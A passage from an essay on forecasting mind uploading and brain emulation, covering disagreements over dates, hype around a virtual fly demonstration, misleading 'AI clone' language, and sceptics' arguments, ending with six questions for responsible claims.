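Forgetting a necessary condition makes the estimate too high. If emulation by either route also required a discovery about memory with a 50 per cent chance of happening by 2100, the overall probability would fall to about 16 per cent. All these numbers are invented, but they show why a small product of probabilities is weak evidence against a technology unless the forecaster has checked for linked steps, alternative routes and missing conditions.

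Sandberg's model includes one such connection, a shared starting date for scanning and neuroscience, so an early start brings both forward. But the model samples the project's budget separately, so progress in neuroscience never leads to more money for computers.

### Why the dates differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the meaning of "emulation". Zanichelli and colleagues leave the level of biological detail open, so forecasters can assume different levels. Sandberg found that emulation would probably not be feasible if it had to include detail down to roughly the level of individual proteins. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues set a demanding standard for behaviour, asking for an emulation whose behaviour nobody could distinguish from the original's.

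Schons's definition includes plasticity. He estimates that a faithful insect emulation would cost about $100 million, but his budget has only question marks for any extra experiments on plasticity and neuromodulation. He also says nobody knows how accurate an emulation must be to preserve a person's identity. djbinder broadly accepts Schons's dates, but only for a generic human brain that can't learn. A copy of a particular person could take much longer.

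Funding matters as much. djbinder estimates the world spends only tens of millions of dollars a year specifically on emulation. At $30 million a year, it would take 1,000 years to spend the $30 billion a first human emulation might cost. So Schons's late-2040s date is partly a forecast that someone will decide to pay for it. djbinder thinks spending on the scale of today's AI industry could make emulation arrive considerably sooner, but doesn't expect it before AGI.

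AI that can do scientific research may be the greatest source of disagreement. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked respondents to name a year without telling them what to assume about AI, so some may have counted on its help and others ignored it. djbinder thinks a determined effort could produce a human emulation one to two years after AGI. But in December 2024, the 49 forecasters on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* put the chance at 1.5 per cent, with a range from 0.1 to 30 per cent. Both could be right, because djbinder calculates how fast a project could go, while the forecasters must also consider whether anyone would start one.

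In October 2025, 434 forecasters on Metaculus gave emulation a 1 per cent chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence.

Traders in the play-money market *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* put the chance at 38 per cent. That is higher than the roughly 20 per cent in Sandberg's model, but the market has had very little trading. One commenter there, who has published on emulation, has become much more pessimistic about achieving it before AGI.

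### Forecasting better imitations

None of these dates applies to behavioural copies. Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI* counts only an emulation that simulates the brain's wiring, so a chatbot that fooled a person's whole family wouldn't qualify. Companies already sell weak behavioural copies, so a date of first arrival would also mean little. A useful forecast would have to name a test, such as matching a person's economic choices as closely as the person does when making them again, or passing as the person to their husband or wife for six months.

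Extending past trends is risky here too. Park and colleagues found that interview-based copies improved by half a percentage point in two years. At that rate, the copies would need more than 40 years to match people's survey answers as well as people match their own. But adding a second kind of data improved the match by about three points at once. When copies reach that level therefore depends less on the next language model than on whether developers can get better records of what people do, and whether people agree to provide them.

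## Does speculation about mind copying overreach?

People have predicted, hoped for and feared copied minds for decades, but nobody has made one so far. Some philosophers, scientists and scholars of technology think this talk misleads the public and does harm. They are right about at least four mistakes: giving dates without grounds, inferring from a demonstration that a system has a mind, calling a behavioural copy a clone, and diverting attention from present problems to distant ones. Sceptics sometimes wrongly conclude that because minds cannot be copied now, they never will be.

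### How an "if" disappears

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) described a way of arguing in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. A speaker begins with something that might become possible, then treats it as a given, and concludes that there is a duty to act now.

His clearest example concerns ageing. If scientists could stop people from ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. That is a fair question about an imaginary situation. But nobody has produced evidence that the research will succeed soon, and by the end of the argument, anyone who doubts that it will seems to be an accomplice to murder.

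The same steps are easy to take with mind copying:

1. If engineers could emulate a person's brain, the person could live on in a computer.
2. Then refusing to scan a dying patient would mean letting someone die unnecessarily.
3. So anyone who opposes funding for emulation is letting people die.

Someone who thinks an upload would be the same person could accept the first two statements. The third also requires that emulation is likely to work, that the money would bring it about in time for those patients, and that no other use of the money could save more lives.

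Nordmann also objects to speakers who reverse the burden of proof. Bostrom had written that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could be false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann answers that being unable to rule something out is not reason enough to take it seriously. He points out that with global warming, people first made sure the trend was real.

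He is right that we learn very little from "nobody has shown it to be impossible", since it is consistent with a chance of 90 per cent and with a chance of one in a million. But Bostrom only asked people to consider the possibility, and that advice looks sensible now that AI systems do a lot of skilled work.

Nordmann's most useful distinction is between what the laws of nature allow and what people can build. Chalmers's argument that a computer could emulate a brain mainly concerns the laws of nature, so an investor or a patient can't learn from it what to expect. In *Against nanoethics*, a blog post about Nordmann's views, Jones reports Nordmann's call for scientists with the courage to make this distinction in public.

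### Dates without grounds

People can also drop the "if" by extrapolating from a trend. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words using signals from their brains. Users could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. According to the minutes, the devices might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate.

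Two measurements can't support that date. If the speed had kept rising by the same amount each year, users would have reached about 22 letters a minute by 2020. If it had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, they would have reached about 180,000, more than 200 times as fast as people talk.

The workshop's date proved nearly right, even if the grounds for it were poor. In 2023, two American teams reported brain implants that let paralysed people produce roughly 60 to 80 words a minute by trying to speak, about half the speed of conversation. Nordmann had denied that any existing trend led towards communicating thoughts at the speed of speech. The implants pick up attempts to speak rather than thoughts, so he could say that he was right, but anyone who took his criticism as a forecast would have been too pessimistic.

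In the 2014 essay *Your mind will not be uploaded*, Jones argues that people accept early dates for uploading because they take metaphors such as the brain's "wiring" too literally, overestimate the speed of progress, and forget that brains evolved while engineers design computers. Above all, he blames wishful thinking by people who don't want to die.

Wishful thinking may explain why someone didn't check a forecast date carefully, but it doesn't show that the date is wrong. It may not be the usual motive, since in the 2020 survey people who feared death were no more interested in cryonics than anyone else. A better way to challenge a forecast is to change its assumptions and see how far the date moves, as Sandberg did with the price of computing.

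Some early dates do not come from any forecaster. General Electric's website reprinted Jones's sceptical 2016 article under a summary stating that Jones "explains transferring one's mind to a computer could be possible in a few decades". Anyone who read only the summary would have taken Jones, a prominent sceptic, for an optimist.

### From a demonstration to a mind

Eon's virtual fly is the clearest recent case of publicity that went beyond the evidence. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* is an especially credible criticism because the foundation itself works on brain emulation and wants the field to succeed.

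Its main complaint is that a ready-made body can turn a badly timed signal into a convincing step, which hides the brain model's faults. The virtual world was also very simple, with one task after another, so there may have been only one sensible thing to do at any moment. In that case nobody could tell whether the brain model had chosen anything. The visual model shown in the video was based on many examples of the same circuit and then trained on a task, so it wasn't a copy of any particular fly. Carboncopies Foundation considers a model without an individual's own memories or synapse strengths to be a generic model, not an upload.

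According to Mindplex, Andregg also said that nobody knew what the fly's experience was, but that Eon took the possibility of experience seriously. This cautious-sounding statement encourages people to worry about an uploaded animal's feelings before anyone has shown that an animal has been uploaded. If simple simulated neurons might feel something, the concern applies equally to the 2024 brain model, which had no body and did not make headlines.

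Worried coverage can spread a claim as effectively as enthusiastic coverage. Al Bawaba's *'Humans are next'* (2026) reported that concerns had flooded social media after Eon "uploaded a fruit fly's brain into a computer". The concerns made sense only if the upload was real. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts promoters' claims about what a technology can do, then warns about it, which helps to sell it. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode on the idea, adds that people who say a technology could ruin everyone are often selling something. *Research as Resistance* (2025) makes a similar point about academics, who can gain funding and publications from a fashionable technology even while criticising it.

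A warning can be good for business and also true, so we can't use Vinsel's idea to determine whether a danger is real. But it gives critics a good reason to check where their facts come from. Someone who warns that AI clones will soon replace every lawyer is repeating a sales pitch. Managers who believe that pitch may dismiss a lawyer, though, and a critic can be right to warn about this even if the clones don't work.

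The Carboncopies Foundation fears that the field will lose its funding and reputation through "science by press release". It compares the Eon episode with cold fusion, which scientists announced at a 1989 press conference, promising limitless energy that they never delivered. Brain emulation shows no sign yet of comparable damage. The foundation wants companies to publish such claims in a leading journal, with open code and data that others can check.

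Releasing code and data probably matters more than the choice of journal. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* noted that Eon had released its claim without a paper or code, which left critics without a defined claim to refute. The reviewer also warned the sphinx's creators that a vivid demonstration without proper controls could fall into "a similar trap".

### When a behavioural copy becomes a "clone"

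A behavioural copy of a person has only some records and a language model's guesses, but the term "AI clone" suggests that everything about the person has been carried over. The term does harm when people rely on that suggestion. A widow may think her husband's replica knows whether he would have wanted her to sell the house, or a manager may let an engineer's "clone" approve a change the engineer has never seen.

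Accuracy figures can mislead in the same way. Park and colleagues reported 85 per cent normalised accuracy in 2024. A company could truthfully advertise that figure, and many customers would think the company had copied 85 per cent of a person, although most of that score could be achieved without interviewing anyone.

A plain description avoids most of this. Customers who read "a program that answers questions as Maya might, based on two years of her emails" know what went into the copy and can guess what it lacks, such as knowledge of a conversation Maya had at lunch.

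### Attention that present harms need

Nordmann calls ethical concern a scarce resource that people shouldn't waste on incredible futures. In his example, talk of mind-reading machines drew attention away from deep brain stimulation, a treatment already in use. Its implanted electrodes can relieve tremors and severe depression, but they can also change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch, which raises awkward questions.

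This problem also arises with mind copying. Eon's claims drew millions of views within days, while the video editor Li Yao was left to search for the advertisements that used a clone of her voice. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that hype always benefits some people at others' expense, and that some people are better able to create it than others. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel thinks that academics who condemn the harms of technology too often study the latest hyped invention, which hardly anyone uses yet.

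Jones worries about funding as much as attention. He argues in *Your mind will not be uploaded* that popular talk of uploading helps computational neuroscience win funds that might do more good in experimental work on diseases such as Alzheimer's, even if the neuroscientists never mention uploading. A reader with four neurological disorders replied that it felt unfair for people without such problems to rule out a way of escaping them. Jones answered that distant dreams shouldn't divert scientists from work that could help people in their lifetimes.

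The expensive Human Brain Project gives his worry some support. But the world spends far too little specifically on emulation to starve medical research.

Nordmann's critics disagree with him about which possibilities deserve concern. A philosopher replied in the same journal a year later that people should direct their concern to whatever is most valuable, whether or not it is current or likely. On this view, it makes sense to prepare for a bad enough outcome even if it is unlikely, and a rule against speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance when they needed it. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation can reveal values and questions that people would otherwise miss.

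This is a good answer to anyone who wants to ban speculation. It helps less in deciding how much to speculate, because weighing an unlikely outcome requires some idea of how unlikely it is. Nordmann would also allow more speculation than his critics suggest. He doesn't object to science fiction as a way of thinking about human nature, and he wants people to question the visions behind research that already has funding. That would include Stanford's brain model and the sale of brain preservation.

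#### The Collingridge dilemma

Another reason to think ahead is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. Society can still steer a technology while it is new, but doesn't yet know what the technology will do. By the time the effects are clear, too many people depend on it for change to be easy.

The dilemma is most pressing for skill copies and behavioural copies. Companies are still deciding what to record and what to put in contracts, so a rule about consent would be fairly easy to introduce today. After ten years of recording, a worker could hardly take back what the company's systems had learned.

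Emulation probably allows more time. The first human scan would be too big to hide, and a convincing mouse emulation should come before it. Even Schons's optimistic dates leave more than ten years between the two. Governments could do a little preparatory work now and start writing laws when somebody emulates a mouse. The exception is djbinder's fastest schedule, in which very capable AI helps researchers get from testing on mice to scanning a person within months. Most parliaments couldn't pass a law that quickly, so it would help to have a draft ready.

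#### Small chances of large changes

Some people argue that emulation deserves attention even if it is very unlikely, because it would change so much. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of human emulation within 30 years, and a one-in-1,000 chance that an early study would then prevent $10 trillion of harm. The expected benefit of the study is:

0.01 × 0.001 × $10 trillion = $100 million

The study would be a bargain at $1 million, but the same reasoning can justify almost anything, including a research institute for teleportation. If someone imagined a harm a million times larger and a thousand times less likely, the case for the study would be 1,000 times stronger without any new evidence.

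So the argument needs limits. The probability should rest on evidence independent of the size of the stakes. Emulation meets this condition better than teleportation does, because researchers have measured real progress, such as the falling cost of mapping a neuron. Early attention should also have some way to help, and its estimated benefit should be reduced by any harm it might do, for instance by speeding up dangerous AI. Even then, the first study will be worth much more than the hundredth. The argument therefore supports having a small number of specialists, but it doesn't justify letting the rights of uploads crowd out attention to voice cloning and workplace recording.

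### From "not now" to "never"

Jones thinks that almost certainly no one now alive can be uploaded. He also doubts that uploading will ever be possible, but says he is much less sure. Many sceptics run these two questions together, and he is sensible to separate them. But he gets bolder as he goes on, beginning with "a high degree of probability" and finishing by saying there is "nothing tentative" about his conclusion for people alive today.

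That advice is reasonable for a 50-year-old but too strong for a child. In the 2024 survey, the median neuroscientist gave a 10 per cent chance of a human emulation by 2075, when someone born in the year of Jones's essay will be 61.

*We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015) is even more sceptical. It argues that anyone copying a brain would have to freeze it instantly, record the state of every molecule, build the copy while nothing in it moved, and restart everything at once. There are physical limits to how precisely anyone can handle molecules, and it expects the plan to run into them.

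Copying a mind would be physically impossible only if every molecule mattered and the brain's activity could never stop. But surgeons sometimes cool patients until the electrical activity in their brains stops, and the patients can wake up with their memories. Long-term memory must therefore be stored in something more durable than that activity. Nobody knows exactly which molecules a copy would need, but no law of physics prevents anyone from finding out.

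Enthusiasts can also be too quick to dismiss sceptics. In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Hanson called Jones's view "generic skepticism" and said he would rather rely on the experts in each field. Jones pointed out, correctly, that he had written more than 4,000 words of technical argument. His central claim, that the brain's basic unit of information processing is the molecule, is specific enough to test, but experts give it little support so far. Most of the neuroscientists in the 2024 survey thought that long-term memories lie mainly in connections and synapse strengths, not in molecular details.

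Transhumanists and their critics sometimes disagree less than they seem to. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits, including death. In *Transhumanism*, Jones introduced *Against Transhumanism*, an e-book of his essays, and called the movement technically wrong and ideologically suspect. Giulio Prisco, who is sympathetic to the movement, still recommended Jones's earlier book on nanotechnology in *Review of ‘Against Transhumanism’ by Richard Jones* (2016). A reader of the review suggested that Jones was a transhumanist without knowing it, but Jones said he was "much too much of a miserable git". In a comment on Jones's announcement of the e-book, Prisco said that he didn't expect the most visionary technologies soon either.

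A failed demonstration doesn't justify saying that minds will never be copied, either. The third reviewer of *The digital sphinx* worried that readers would remember the worm-driven fly and dismiss all attempts to join brain models to bodies, a conclusion the paper never suggested.

### What a responsible claim should state

Anyone making a claim about mind copying, hopeful or sceptical, should be able to answer six questions:

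1. **What is the copy a copy of?** A skill, a person's answers, a typical brain and one individual's brain are very different things.
2. **What would count as success?** The developers should choose the test before they see the result, and let somebody else run it.
3. **Which parts are real?** They should say what they measured, what they guessed and what they set by hand, and release the code and data.
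4. **What would a simpler system score?** For a behavioural copy, this means a model without the person's records. For an emulation, it means one with shuffled wiring.
5. **How likely is it, and by when?** A date needs a probability and the assumptions behind it, especially about money and AI. "Never" needs a named obstacle, and a reason to think that nobody can get around it.
6. **What should anyone do now?** The speaker should explain what would be lost by waiting.

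Andregg's claim of "a real uploaded animal" fails the first four tests. An honest version might say: "We connected a published model of a fly's brain to a virtual body. We chose by hand which neurons start its walking, grooming and feeding routines. It can't learn, and we haven't checked whether it would behave the same way if its wiring were shuffled." Neuroscientists would have had little to object to in that version, though fewer people would have shared it.

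"Your mind will not be uploaded" does better because Jones names the obstacle he sees and explains it at length, but it gives no odds. A sceptic could pass by saying, "I put the chance of uploading anyone now over 50 at less than 1 per cent, because I think a model would have to track molecules. I'd change my mind if an emulated mouse remembered a maze that the living mouse had learned."
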